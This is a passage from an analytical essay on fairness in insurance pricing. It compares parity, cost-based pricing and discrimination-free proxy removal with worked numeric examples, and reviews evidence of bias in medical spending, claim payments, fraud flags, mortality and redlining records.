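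Even with perfect records, a driver's expected cost depends on what the insurer knows about the driver. In the 400/500 example, a driver from B costs 500 euros on average, but a driver whose group the insurer does not know costs 450 on average. A flat premium of 450 therefore equals the expected cost of the people who pay it, just as separate premiums of 400 and 500 do. The flat premium fails sufficiency because that criterion involves comparing A with B. Baumann and Loi leave the choice of groups to society.

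The solidarity objection starts from the point that statistics cannot settle which differences between people may affect what they pay. Heras and colleagues point out that the distance people drive at night predicts their claims well, but only 30% of Americans consider it a legitimate basis for pricing, since it penalises people who work night shifts. PartnerRe (2026), a reinsurer, warns that looking only at outcomes for groups risks ignoring "legitimate risk-based differences", but according to the objection, deciding which differences are legitimate is a political judgement.

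Community rating, in which everyone pays the same price for the same cover, is the clearest example of a society making that judgement. Boonen and colleagues cite Ireland's private health insurance, where premiums within a plan do not depend on a person's health. Baumann and Loi accept that society may owe people health care and that the state may then compel the healthy to contribute, and they do not intend their argument for sufficiency to apply to such insurance.

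Pantin replies that governments should normally help unlucky people through taxes instead of premiums, partly because subsidies through premiums can go to the wrong people. For example, poor families might live in cheap houses next to a forest that often burns, while rich families live in inherited mansions far from it. A ban on pricing by circumstances people did not choose would stop insurers from charging the poor more for the fire risk, but also from charging them less for their cheaper houses. Pantin concedes, however, that the case for community rating is strong where insurance regulation is the only politically feasible way to meet a basic need. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* also takes a middle position. It rejects the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust but defends only a limited right to price by risk.

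### Whether a claim payment can be biased

Supporters of cost-based pricing have a good reply to people who distrust the labels. Unlike a fraud flag, a paid claim is money the insurer owed, even if the police blamed the wrong driver. Without insurance, the blamed driver would have owed it. By Baumann and Loi's measure, cover for B's drivers is therefore worth 500 euros a year, even if 100 euros of that comes from false blame.

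The reply assumes that the insurer paid what it owed. Barry and Charpentier describe American life insurers in the late nineteenth century that charged everyone the same premium but paid claims differently according to skin colour. Checking for parity in premiums would not have revealed this, but checking for sufficiency would have, because the same premium bought less for Black policyholders.

But sufficiency detects underpayment only if the premiums have not adjusted to it. In the underpaid-claims case of the 400/500 example, B's drivers lose 600 euros a year on average, but the insurer pays them 500 and charges them 500. Drivers in A who also pay 500 get 500 back on average, so the premiums pass the test, even though A's drivers recover their whole loss and B's drivers are left 100 short. If the handlers paid B's drivers 4,000 euros per claim instead of 5,000, the next model would charge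 them 400. The underpayment would then look like a discount, and the premiums would pass the test again.

Denuit and colleagues prove that the best estimate of claims from an insurer's rating factors is always calibrated for each of those factors. The proof holds for any recorded amount, including one that prejudiced claims handlers decided. Baumann and Loi suggest that sufficiency can expose errors that come from biased data. This works only if the test claims are more reliable than the training claims, for example because the insurer has since replaced its handlers. In simulations in Baumann's thesis, corrections to a finished model dealt with many kinds of bias but worked less well when the target itself was mismeasured.

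The records also miss losses that people never claim for. Barry and Charpentier recount American hearings on the use of credit scores in insurance, where public representatives argued that the scores predict whether people file a claim after an accident, not whether they have one. If so, people who are more likely to file would still pay more under the cost-based view, because a filed claim is a real cost, but the difference in premiums could not be defended as a reward for careful driving.

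Of the three reasons for charging by cost, solvency is the least weakened by label bias, because past payments predict future ones well as long as the insurer's claims handlers behave the same way. The incentive argument holds only where recorded costs depend on something the policyholder can change. For example, the 100 euros that B's drivers pay because of false blame will not make them drive better.

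Biased labels weaken the fairness argument most. In the case of false blame, B's drivers do add cost to the pool, but the police caused it. Baumann and Loi acknowledge that people may not be responsible for the risk they carry, and that relieving them would require the kind of subsidy their argument leaves out. So whether B should pay the extra 100 is again a question of solidarity. In the case of underpaid claims, the fairness argument fails by its own standard, because equal premiums do not buy equal cover.

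To correct the underpayment, the insurer would have to pay B's claims in full. Neither parity nor a lower premium would do this. B's expected cost and calibrated premium would then rise to 600 euros. B's drivers would pay 100 euros more and receive 100 euros more on average, and those who had accidents would get the cover they had bought.

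## The view that only proxy discrimination should be removed

Parity removes every difference between the groups' premium distributions, while cost-based pricing keeps any difference that the claims data support. Under a third view, whether a difference is acceptable depends on how it arises. An insurer may charge group B's drivers more on average if they live near more dangerous roads, but it may not charge drivers in a postcode more because many of B's drivers live there. That would be proxy discrimination, the use of permitted variables to infer a protected attribute and price by it.

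The actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich have developed this position most fully. Their paper *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022) compares two rating factors for health insurance. A customer's native language may reveal their ethnic group while having little direct effect on claims, so a model that uses it mostly discriminates by proxy. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it directly raises medical costs. The researchers want to keep diabetes in the model and remove only the part of its effect that comes from guessing the customer's ethnic group.

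### Three prices

Let Y be a policyholder's claims, X the characteristics that the insurer may use, and D the protected attribute. The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(x,d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

This is the most accurate prediction, but it charges people differently because of their group, which is direct discrimination. The unawareness price leaves D out:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] = Σ_d μ(x,d) · P(D = d | X = x).

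Leaving D out is not enough because, as the sum shows, the price is still an average of the group-specific costs, weighted by the probability that a person with characteristics x belongs to each group. A model that fits the claims well reflects these probabilities even if the insurer never calculates them or holds any data on group membership.

The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everyone:

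μ*(x) = Σ_d μ(x,d) · P*(D = d).

The usual weights are the groups' shares of the portfolio. The insurer needs to know people's groups to estimate μ(x,d), but not to quote a price.

### The same gap with different causes

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and cost 400 and 500 euros per driver, as before. Postcode 1 contains 80% of B's drivers and 20% of A's, and the rest live in postcode 2. The insurer may use postcode but not group.

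If cost depends only on group, moving to another postcode doesn't change a driver's cost. But a model without the group variable sets the price at 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 400 = 480 euros in postcode 1 and 420 euros in postcode 2. Group A's drivers in postcode 1 therefore pay 80 euros more than they cost. The discrimination-free price is 450 euros for everyone.

If cost depends only on postcode, the averages of 400 and 500 imply costs of about 533 euros in postcode 1 and 367 in postcode 2. All three prices are then the same, and the whole gap between the groups remains.

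Postcode and group may both affect a driver's cost. Suppose group A's drivers cost 480 euros in postcode 1 and 380 in postcode 2, while group B's cost 520 and 420. The unawareness prices differ by 124 euros between postcodes, although living in postcode 1 adds only 100 to a driver's cost. The discrimination-free prices differ by 100.

| Cost depends on | Unawareness price, postcodes 1 and 2 | Discrimination-free price, postcodes 1 and 2 | Gap between groups, unawareness | Gap between groups, discrimination-free |
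|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 480, 420 | 450, 450 | 36 | 0 |
| Postcode only | 533, 367 | 533, 367 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 512, 388 | 500, 400 | 74 | 60 |

The discrimination-free prices cover the claims in these examples, but not always. The unawareness price covers them on average, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain to practitioners in *Insurance Pricing*. In a made-up health portfolio from the 2022 paper, women account for 85% of smokers' years of cover and 30% of non-smokers', and they claim more often than men. Ignoring sex gives 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. The discrimination-free rates are 0.200 and 0.184, but they predict 110.77 claims in total when the portfolio had 112. The insurer can make up the shortfall by increasing the weight on women's costs from 44.8% to 48.3%, or by raising every price by about 1.1%.

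### Detecting and measuring a proxy

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy discrimination by comparing two portfolios. They have the same mix of groups, the same mix of permitted characteristics and the same expected cost for each combination of the two. They differ only in how the permitted characteristics are distributed across the groups. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in both portfolios. If half of each group lived in postcode 1, the unawareness prices in the group-only case would change from 480 and 420 to 450 and 450, so unawareness pricing fails this test. The discrimination-free price would stay at 450.

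A proxy can affect prices only if the permitted characteristics carry information about group membership and group still affects expected cost once the insurer knows those characteristics. For example, if data from a driver's car made the driver's sex useless for predicting claims, the model would gain nothing by inferring sex.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats proxy discrimination as omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a relevant variable, related variables absorb its effect. An auditor can therefore fit the model with and without the protected attribute and see how the other coefficients change. In the postcode example, adding group to the model reduces the effect of postcode from 60 euros to zero in the first row and from 124 to 100 in the third, but leaves it at 167 in the second. According to the paper, a 2023 draft regulation from Colorado and a 2007 US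 Federal Trade Commission study of credit scores in car insurance follow the same logic.

An auditor can also test how well the permitted variables predict group membership. According to the paper, this is weaker evidence because it shows only that proxy discrimination is possible. The postcode predicts a driver's group with 80% accuracy in every row of the table, including the one with no proxy discrimination.

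In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) turn the definition into a score from 0 to 1. They accept any price that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the group-specific costs, as long as the weights are the same for everyone and add up to at most one. Charging everyone the same price is therefore acceptable. The score is the average squared distance from the insurer's prices to the closest acceptable ones, divided by the variance of the insurer's prices. The unawareness prices in the table score 1, 0 and about 0.04.

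The paper also measures disparity as the share of the variance in prices between the groups' averages. This share is 0.36 in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish a proxy from a difference in road risk. In real motor insurance data with ethnicity as the protected attribute, Lindholm and colleagues found substantial proxy discrimination for one ethnic group and identified the variables that contributed to it.

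### Which biased labels the method corrects

These prices and tests all take the recorded costs as correct. What happens to label bias depends on which variable it follows.

In the earlier case, the police wrongly blame B's drivers. If they do so equally often in both postcodes, the records match the group-only row, so the discrimination-free price is the same as under parity, and both groups share the cost of the false claims.

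Suppose the police are too quick to blame anyone who has an accident in postcode 1. The fair cost is 367 euros everywhere, but false blame adds 167 euros in postcode 1. This adds an average of 133 euros for B's drivers and 33 for A's, because more of B's drivers live there. The records are the same as in the postcode-only row, so the discrimination-free price keeps the distortion and the 2026 score for proxy discrimination is zero. Parity would at least close the gap between the groups.

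Some distortions depend on both variables. In the earlier example of one city's police, B's drivers in the city had a recorded cost of 600 euros and everyone else had 400. The discrimination-free price is 500 in the city and 400 elsewhere. This halves the overcharge for the drivers whom the police wronged, who still paid 550 when each group's premiums were shifted to a common average. It also gives the rest of B no undeserved discount, but any of A's drivers who live in the city pay 100 euros too much.

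If none of A's drivers live in the city, the insurer has no record of what they would cost there. Lindholm and colleagues discuss a similar problem with education as a rating factor, since no man has a degree from a girls' college. The insurer can drop the variable or extrapolate from other data, but it cannot test the extrapolation. If the groups are completely segregated, postcode is a perfect proxy, and the insurer has no evidence to correct for it because the claims data cannot show whether the extra cost comes from the group or the place.

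### Why parity is a different requirement

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm and colleagues prove that avoiding proxy discrimination and satisfying demographic parity are separate conditions, and neither guarantees the other. The postcode-only row is an example of a price that avoids proxy discrimination without satisfying parity. Their own example of such a price also fails equalised odds and predictive parity. In it, expected claims depend only on age, but the men are ten years older on average and their claims vary more. Pricing by age involves no inference about sex, yet men pay more on average, and among people with the same premium, men's claims are more spread out.

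That example fails predictive parity only because the spread of claims differs between the groups. Their average claims match at every premium, so it would pass the weaker test that Baumann and Loi prefer. The discrimination-free price fails even that test in the group-only row, because it sets the same premium for groups with different costs.

The paper's appendix illustrates the second half of the result with an example that also works with the postcode figures. Suppose a driver's expected cost is m, an amount that depends on mileage, plus 100 euros if the driver is in B and minus 60 if the driver lives in postcode 1, which now has safer roads. Mileage is unrelated to group or postcode. In postcode 1, a model without the group variable adds 80 euros because 80% of the drivers are in B, and subtracts 60 for the roads. In postcode 2, it adds 20 and subtracts nothing. Every driver therefore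 pays m + 20, and parity holds, but only because the proxy effect cancels the real effect of the roads.

The discrimination-free price is m − 10 in postcode 1 and m + 50 in postcode 2. If m averages 400 euros, A's drivers pay 438 on average and B's pay 402, although they cost 388 and 452. Removing the proxy has created a gap between groups that had equal premiums, and the group with lower costs now pays more. With other figures, the disadvantaged group could end up paying more. Lindholm and colleagues say that their method is not meant to correct historical or current injustices.

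A price can satisfy all three group criteria and still discriminate directly. In the 2024 paper's example, group membership shifts a rating factor without affecting claims. This could happen if the police added one false fault to the record of every driver in group B. Suppose true faults are equally common in both groups, and expected cost is 300 euros plus 100 for each true fault. An insurer that knows a driver's group can subtract the false fault and price everyone correctly. But two drivers with the same recorded faults would then pay different amounts because of their group.

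The discrimination-free price in this case is 250 euros plus 100 for each recorded fault. Two drivers who each have one true fault cost the insurer 400 euros apiece, but the one in A pays 350 and the one in B pays 450. The claims are accurate but the driving record is biased, and the insurer can't correct that record if a rule forbids using the driver's group in the price.

Lindholm and colleagues also object to how parity corrections divide costs. In their health example, expected cost equals age, plus 20 for women aged 20 to 40 and minus 10 for men. A woman of 30 and a woman of 50 both have an expected cost of 50. A parity correction that works only on finished premiums, as the barycentre does, gives both women the same discount, although pregnancy explains only the younger woman's extra cost. The discrimination-free price is 35 for everyone aged 30 and 45 for everyone aged 50, so people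 of the same age share the cost of pregnancy.

Insurers can also reach parity by adjusting the inputs, for example by treating a woman of 35 and a man of 45 as if both were 40. The model then cannot infer sex from the adjusted age. But the adjustment depends on sex, so Lindholm and colleagues regard it as direct discrimination unless the adjusted age means something in its own right. They conclude that parity is not a reasonable requirement for insurance portfolios.

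### Noisy records, several attributes and long contracts

Insurers can estimate the discrimination-free price by weighting records, much as in the reweighing method described earlier, except that these weights balance the groups across postcodes instead of labels. Each record gets the weight P(D = d) / P(D = d | X = x). In postcode 1, this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B's drivers and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A's, which gives the groups equal total weight there.

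Many insurers do not know which group each customer belongs to. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose that a trusted third party hold this information with noise deliberately added. Suppose each customer's recorded group has an 80% chance of being correct. In the group-only case, drivers recorded as B would cost 480 euros on average and those recorded as A 420. If the third party ignored the noise, the "discrimination-free" prices would be about 472 and 428 euros in the two postcodes, so most of the proxy effect would remain. If the groups are the same size, dividing the observed gap of 60 euros by 2 × 0.8 − 1 recovers the true gap of 100.

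This correction depends on knowing how accurate the records are. A third party that believed they were 90% accurate would estimate a gap of 75 euros, and one that believed they were 70% accurate would estimate 150. Zhang, Liu and Shi likewise found, in simulations and on 1,338 US health insurance records, that underestimating the accuracy did more harm than overestimating it. They propose estimating the accuracy from customers whose group is certain, but on the health insurance data their estimates were too low, the more harmful error, at all three noise levels.

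Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define pricing as fair if a small proportional change in the protected attribute leaves the premium unchanged. They look for probabilities that meet this condition, keep the expected loss the same for each set of permitted characteristics, and are otherwise as close as possible to the real ones. Such probabilities may not exist when there are several protected attributes, so Miao and Pesenti solve the problem for each attribute separately and combine the results.

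Keeping expected losses the same prevents cross-subsidies between customers with different permitted characteristics. It also leaves pure premiums unchanged, so the group-only prices would stay at 480 and 420. The method can change premiums that include an extra charge for uncertainty.

For life and long-term care insurance, Lim and colleagues apply fair-pricing methods to each transition rate, such as the rate of moving from healthy to disabled, and then calculate premiums from the adjusted rates. They illustrate this with data from the University of Michigan Health and Retirement Study. Averaging the groups' rates can give a different price from averaging their costs. Suppose a lifetime pension is bought by equal numbers of people from two groups, whose death rates are constant at 2% and 4% a year. They will live another 50 and 25 years on average, so the insurer should expect to make 37.5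 years of payments per person. The average death rate of 3% implies only about 33 years, so a price based on it would be about 11% too low, ignoring interest.

### Which characteristics are legitimate

The discrimination-free price takes the list of permitted characteristics as given. The causal objection is that this list must be justified, because a characteristic can itself result from discrimination. Causal methods begin with a diagram of which variables influence which others. Suppose redlining pushed B's families into postcode 1, where bad roads now cause accidents. Group then affects cost through postcode. If the insurer merely happened to attract more of B's drivers from postcode 1, group does not affect cost in this way. The discrimination-free prices are the same in both situations, at 533 and 367.

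*Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) lists counterfactual fairness as a possible criterion. Under this criterion, a person's premium would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Postcode prices fail this test under the redlining account, because a driver from B who had been born into A would probably live in postcode 2 and pay 367 euros. Postcode prices pass the test under the other account.

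Hardy also defines conditional demographic parity, which compares premiums only among people with the same "designated allowable covariates". If postcode is one of these covariates, even the proxy prices of 480 and 420 satisfy this criterion, since everyone in a postcode pays the same. If there are no allowable covariates, the insurer must achieve full parity.

According to Lim and colleagues, Araiza Iturria and colleagues (2024) used a causal framework to identify when the discrimination-free formula may be socially acceptable and when it may be inappropriate. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs to define direct and indirect discrimination and to sort pricing methods into five families: best-estimate, unaware, aware, hyperaware and corrective.

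The result also depends on which characteristics the insurer records. Suppose B's drivers cost 100 euros more only because they drive further. If the insurer records mileage and may use it, the discrimination-free price keeps the whole gap. Otherwise, the model attributes the extra cost to group membership, and the formula removes the gap by averaging that cost across both groups.

Lindholm and colleagues reply that their method has a narrower aim, which is to stop the insurer from inferring the attributes that law or society has decided to protect. A model can infer these attributes from correlations alone, whatever caused them. The correlations often reflect who happens to buy from a particular company, and insurers rarely understand the causal links among many rating factors. Some causes of accidents, such as a driver's state of mind, never appear in the data. Under additional causal assumptions,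 their formula also measures the causal effect of the permitted characteristics on claims.

This is a good reason to remove proxies without waiting for a complete causal diagram, but it is not a reason to trust the list. Lindholm and colleagues raise a difficult case themselves. Detailed driving data may predict claims so well that knowing a driver's group doesn't improve the prediction, and all three prices are then the same. But driving at night may be common among people of a particular race because of past restrictions on jobs and housing. Lindholm and colleagues therefore think that insurers should still monitor differences between groups, and that adjusting the inputs is a valuable option if the source of a difference is troubling.

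More detailed data create a similar problem when labels are biased. As an insurer's records describe more precisely where and how people drive, the model can attribute more of the bias to permitted characteristics, and the discrimination-free price will remove less of it.

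## How far insurance records carry historical bias

Parity, relabelling, cost-based pricing and proxy removal each suit a different kind of error, so an insurer needs to know which kind its records contain. The earlier examples of wrongly blamed drivers and underpaid claims in group B were hypothetical. The evidence of bias in real records is strong for medical spending, suggestive for claim payments, and limited for fraud flags and motor accidents. Some errors make a disadvantaged group look riskier than it is, while others make it look cheaper to insure.

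### Medical spending

The clearest evidence comes from a model that allocates care, not one that sets premiums. US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that is widely used and typical of the industry. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

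The bias arose because the algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness. As Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to be fair?*, less money has historically gone to Black patients than to other patients with the same needs. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 a year on a patient in group A, but only 80% as much, $8,000, on an equally sick patient in group B. A programme that accepts patients with predicted costs above $9,000 will take the patient from A and turn away the patient from B.

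This is a strong case because the researchers had a measure of health besides cost. They also compared people with the same score, so they did not have to assume that the two groups were equally healthy overall.

In a pricing model, the same data would have the opposite effect. B's patient would pay $2,000 less than A's, in line with the insurer's lower spending on B. B's patients pay less only because they get less care, so the discount is poor compensation, but the study is not evidence that a model trained on spending overcharges Black customers. Parity would raise B's premiums without improving its patients' care. If B's access to care later improved, a model trained on the old records would charge B too little.

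### Claim payments

Prejudice can also affect how much an insurer pays for a loss. *Race discrimination in the adjudication of claims* (Lin, Browne and Hofmann, 2022) examined insurance claims from eight earthquakes in Oklahoma between 2010 and 2016. An earthquake damages many homes at once, so researchers can compare claims from the same event at similar distances from the epicentre. Lin and colleagues found that insurers were less likely to pay claims from areas with a higher share of Black residents, and paid less when they did pay.

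*Race Discrimination in the Adjudication of Claims*, a 2020 working paper by Browne, Hofmann and Lin, reports that insurers paid 253 of 846 claims. In the ten ZIP codes (US postal areas) with the highest share of Black residents, they paid 8 of 52 claims, or 15%. In the ten with the lowest share, they paid 23 of 43, or 53%. Both groups exclude ZIP codes with only one claim.

Part of that difference could come from distance or the strength of the earthquake. After adjusting for both, Browne and colleagues estimated that a claim from an area that was 81% Black was about 19 percentage points less likely to be paid than one from an area that was less than 1% Black. The association roughly doubled when they also adjusted for policy details and for local income, home values and building age. Among paid claims, their estimates imply that payments were between 14% and 28% lower in an area that was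 19% Black than in one that was 9% Black, depending on the model.

The study has serious weaknesses. It uses the racial mix of ZIP codes instead of each claimant's race, and has no direct measure of the damage to each house. Earthquake deductibles averaged about $6,250, so insurers could properly refuse many claims for minor damage. In the two models that allowed for unobserved differences between ZIP codes, the link between race and the chance of payment was marginally significant or not significant. Most of the other models based their margins of error on just eight earthquakes, which can make results look more precise than they are.

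Adjusters might also have been more suspicious of some areas because people there filed weaker claims. The working paper favoured this explanation because, among places where the US Geological Survey considered damage impossible, more claims came from areas with more Black residents. The published version reports no evidence of such a link, which removes the main support for that explanation.

An insurer can pay one group less even if its adjusters aren't prejudiced. Browne and colleagues argue that an insurer settles a claim when settling costs less than it expects a dispute to cost. Suppose two homeowners each have a $10,000 loss, and the insurer estimates that one has a 60% chance of winning in court and the other 40%. Ignoring legal fees, it would offer up to $6,000 to the first and $4,000 to the second. If Black claimants expect to do worse in court, they may also accept less. Competition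 offers policyholders little protection at this stage because they have already chosen an insurer.

*Disparities in property insurance relief among socially vulnerable Texas communities* (Hedquist, Salas and colleagues, 2023) examined 502,040 claims from a 2021 winter storm in Texas. By 13 months after the storm, insurers had closed 39.2% of the claims without payment. One month after the storm, ZIP codes with a Hispanic share 24.7 percentage points higher had denial rates about 3.6 points higher. The share of Black residents had no significant link with denials, but when the researchers gave more weight to larger areas, a higher Black share was associated with fewer denials.

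Hedquist and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so they could not separate the effect of ethnicity from those of poverty, education or language. They also could not tell how many of the denied claims were valid. The two studies make unequal payment plausible but do not establish a consistent racial pattern.

When insurers underpay a group by paying fewer of its claims and paying less on each one, the two effects multiply. If they pay the group's claims half as often as they should and 20% less each time, the recorded cost is 60% below what fair treatment would have produced, and the next pricing model trained on those records will set a lower premium for the group.

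### Fraud flags

Fraud records can show a false difference between groups even if investigators never make a mistake. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of groups A and B, and 1% are fraudulent in both. It investigates 500 claims from A and 1,500 from B, all chosen at random, and finds 5 frauds in A and 15 in B. If it then records every other claim as honest, B's recorded fraud rate is three times A's. Every fraud label is correct, but the insurer has labeled 95 frauds in A and 85 in B as honest.

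The next year's results will seem to confirm the pattern. If the insurer divides 2,000 investigations in proportion to the frauds it found, it will again investigate 500 claims from A and 1,500 from B, and again find 5 frauds in A and 15 in B. If it investigates only the group with the higher recorded rate, it will find 20 frauds in B and none in A.

Favier and colleagues distinguish selection bias, an unrepresentative choice of cases, from label bias. In this example, the insurer turns selection bias into label bias by marking uninvestigated claims as honest. If it trained only on investigated claims, it would find a 1% fraud rate in both groups, because it chose which claims to investigate at random within each group. Real insurers mostly investigate suspicious claims, so discarding uninvestigated claims would not solve the problem.

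More investigation also puts more honest people at risk of being falsely accused. If investigators wrongly flag 2% of the honest claims they examine, they will accuse about 10 honest people in A and 30 in B.

Favier and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a model to select parents for fraud checks and falsely accused thousands of them. The system disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality, and its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. Favier and colleagues consider it plausible, but do not prove, that Dutch citizens were quicker to report foreigners than one another. The case concerns a public benefit, but an insurer that relies on tips could have the same problem.

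The main insurance case is *Huskey v. State Farm*. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner there, joined in March 2023. They allege that the company uses fraud-prediction algorithms that subject Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. They also allege a feedback loop like the one above, in which closer scrutiny of Black claimants finds more fraud and leads to still closer scrutiny. Wynn says her claim for storm damage took about three months longer to resolve than a white neighbour's similar claim.

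Their complaint cites a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest:

| Experience reported in the survey | Black customers | White customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 30% | 39% |
| Asked for additional material | 64% | 46% |
| At least three interactions with staff | 58% | 49% |

The difference in requests for material is the clearest, with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. The difference in interactions doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. State Farm objected that the survey may not have adjusted for factors other than race.

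In September 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against State Farm under two provisions of the Fair Housing Act but let a claim under a third proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). The court had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling is not a finding that State Farm discriminated.

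According to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge wrote in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". In February 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. The court had not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent other Black customers, or decided whether State Farm broke the law.

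The Consumer Federation of America's *How racial discrimination in homeowners insurance contributes to systemic racism and redlining* reports that Carla Campbell-Jackson, a former State Farm employee of 28 years, alleged that senior executives pressed investigators to examine and deny as many inner-city claims as possible. If true, this would distort fraud labels directly. The survey measures delay and paperwork, so even if its findings are accurate, the labels would be biased only if the extra scrutiny changed which claims State Farm recorded as fraudulent.

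### Mortality

Deaths are harder to misrecord than fraud, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate mortality figures. Barry and Charpentier recount that Massachusetts banned life insurers in 1884 from charging Black and white customers different premiums. Frederick L. Hoffman responded in 1896 with a book, supported by the insurer Prudential, that presented evidence of higher mortality among Black Americans. He argued that charging them the same rate as white customers would be statistically unfair, so insurers could comply with the law only by refusing to cover them. In practice, this made Black Americans uninsurable.

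Hoffman inferred that the difference was innate, while others would have looked for its causes in environment and social conditions. Group averages alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose the annual death rate is 1% in good housing and 2% in bad housing, regardless of race. If 20% of group A and 70% of group B live in bad housing, their death rates are 1.2% and 1.7%. Both averages are correct, but a member of group B who lives in good housing and is charged for the group's average risk pays 70% too much.

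An insurer that recorded housing could test its theory by comparing people from groups A and B in similar homes. It couldn't do this if it refused to insure group B, because it would have no policyholders from B to compare.

B's death rate, like the higher costs of the redlined house, involves no label bias if the insurer counted deaths correctly. A higher death rate makes life insurance more expensive but a lifetime pension cheaper. Hoffman's case is evidence of how an insurer used mortality figures to justify exclusion, but it does not establish that modern death records are wrong.

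### Fault and traffic enforcement

The best evidence of biased fault records concerns sex and age. Browne and colleagues describe two studies by Doerpinghaus and co-authors (2003 and 2008) that used a 1997 survey of closed motor injury claims. After controlling for actual fault, the studies found that claims adjusters assigned more blame to female, young and elderly drivers, and that women received lower payments than men.

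A wrong decision about fault can move costs from one driver's record to another's. Suppose a woman and a man collide, each suffers a $10,000 loss, and the law makes each driver's insurer pay for the other driver's loss in proportion to fault. The woman is 20% at fault, but an adjuster decides on 40%. Her insurer pays $4,000 instead of $2,000, and the man's insurer pays $6,000 instead of $8,000. Her record now looks $2,000 worse and his $2,000 better, but the total is still $10,000. In the earlier example of false blame, B's extra claims inflated the total, which could also make the average premium too high.

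These studies are old and do not test for racial differences. They make it plausible that adjusters or police officers blame some groups too often, but they do not show that this has raised Black drivers' recorded claim costs.

Biased traffic enforcement usually enters a pricing model through speeding tickets, a rating factor that can be biased even when the claim costs are accurate. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 20% of drivers in each are dangerous. In A, the police ticket 25% of dangerous drivers and 5% of careful ones. In B, they watch more closely and ticket 50% of dangerous drivers and 10% of careful ones. The insurer uses tickets but not group membership to predict who is dangerous.

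The model predicts that 21.8% of group B's drivers and 18.2% of group A's are dangerous, although the true figure is 20% in both. 18% of B's drivers have a ticket, compared with 9% of A's. A ticket can still seem a fair basis for a surcharge, because 56% of ticketed drivers are dangerous in both groups. The insurer could discover the model's error by comparing predictions with actual claims in each group, if it knew each driver's group.

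Premium comparisons are weaker evidence of bias in insurance records. An insurer that charges more than claims justify may still have accurate claims records, and premiums that match recorded claims could be based on biased records. Larson and colleagues (2017), cited by Barry and Charpentier, found that average motor liability premiums were 10% higher in US ZIP codes associated with minority populations. Insurers attribute such differences to a higher risk of accidents in those neighbourhoods, according to *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017). Browne and colleagues cite studies from 1998 and 2001 that reported no evidence of racial discrimination in insurance pricing.

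### Property and redlining

Redlining affected insurance records partly by keeping people out of them. Wriggins (2022) describes how, around the mid-twentieth century, private insurers called large Black areas of American cities "blighted" and refused to insure any homes there, without clear evidence that the risk was higher. Affordable car insurance was also hard to find in places such as Harlem, where complaints of race discrimination went back to the 1930s. An insurer that sold no policies in an area had no claims data from there to check its judgement against.

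Some later cases involved worse treatment as well as exclusion. Inside Climate News' *As Extreme Weather Worsens, Black and Hispanic Homeowners Are Paying More* describes a $17.5 million 1990s settlement over allegations that Nationwide discouraged agents from selling in Black neighbourhoods and used racial profiling to deny cover. American Family agreed to pay Black homeowners more than $16 million over inferior policies and refusals based on race.

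Policies that cover less can make a neighbourhood look cheaper to insure than it is. If a house needs $20,000 of repairs but its policy covers only $12,000, the insurer records a cost of $12,000. A model that doesn't adjust for the difference in cover will underestimate the cost of a full policy in that neighbourhood.

Redlining may also have raised actual losses, as with the run-down house described earlier. Barry and Charpentier report that financial institutions' refusal to serve Black areas led to worse services and infrastructure in some cities. According to the news organisation Capital B, formerly redlined areas face higher risks from floods, fires and extreme heat, partly because they are in more vulnerable places.

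Redlining's contribution to today's losses is difficult to estimate because some neighbourhoods may have been prone to flooding before they were redlined. Measuring it would require comparing areas that had similar hazards and buildings before lenders and insurers treated them differently, and present-day claims do not record those earlier conditions.

*Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026) compared home insurance premiums across ZIP codes. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which published the study, reports that after adjusting for risk, gaps of 10% remained for predominantly Black areas and 11% for predominantly Hispanic ones. In Florida, premiums were 58% higher in predominantly Hispanic areas than in predominantly white ones, a difference of $5,014 a year.

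The study used 216,151 test quotes, and the Consumer Federation of America does not claim in its notes on the method that the study proves a causal link. The researchers did not measure insurers' losses, so they could not tell whether the claims records were biased. Underpaying claims would lower a neighbourhood's recorded cost, so it would not explain the higher premiums. If insurers both charge a neighbourhood more and underpay its claims, the claims model will miss part of the harm, and that part will not be visible in the premium.

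### What an insurer could detect

These problems can be sorted into wrong records, wrong targets and accurate records of unjust conditions. Underpaid claims fall between the first two, because the ledger correctly records what the insurer paid, but that amount is less than it owed. Biased traffic tickets are not in the table because they are inputs, not labels.

| Label | Possible problem | How the disadvantaged group looks | Evidence that could reveal it |
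|---|---|---|---|
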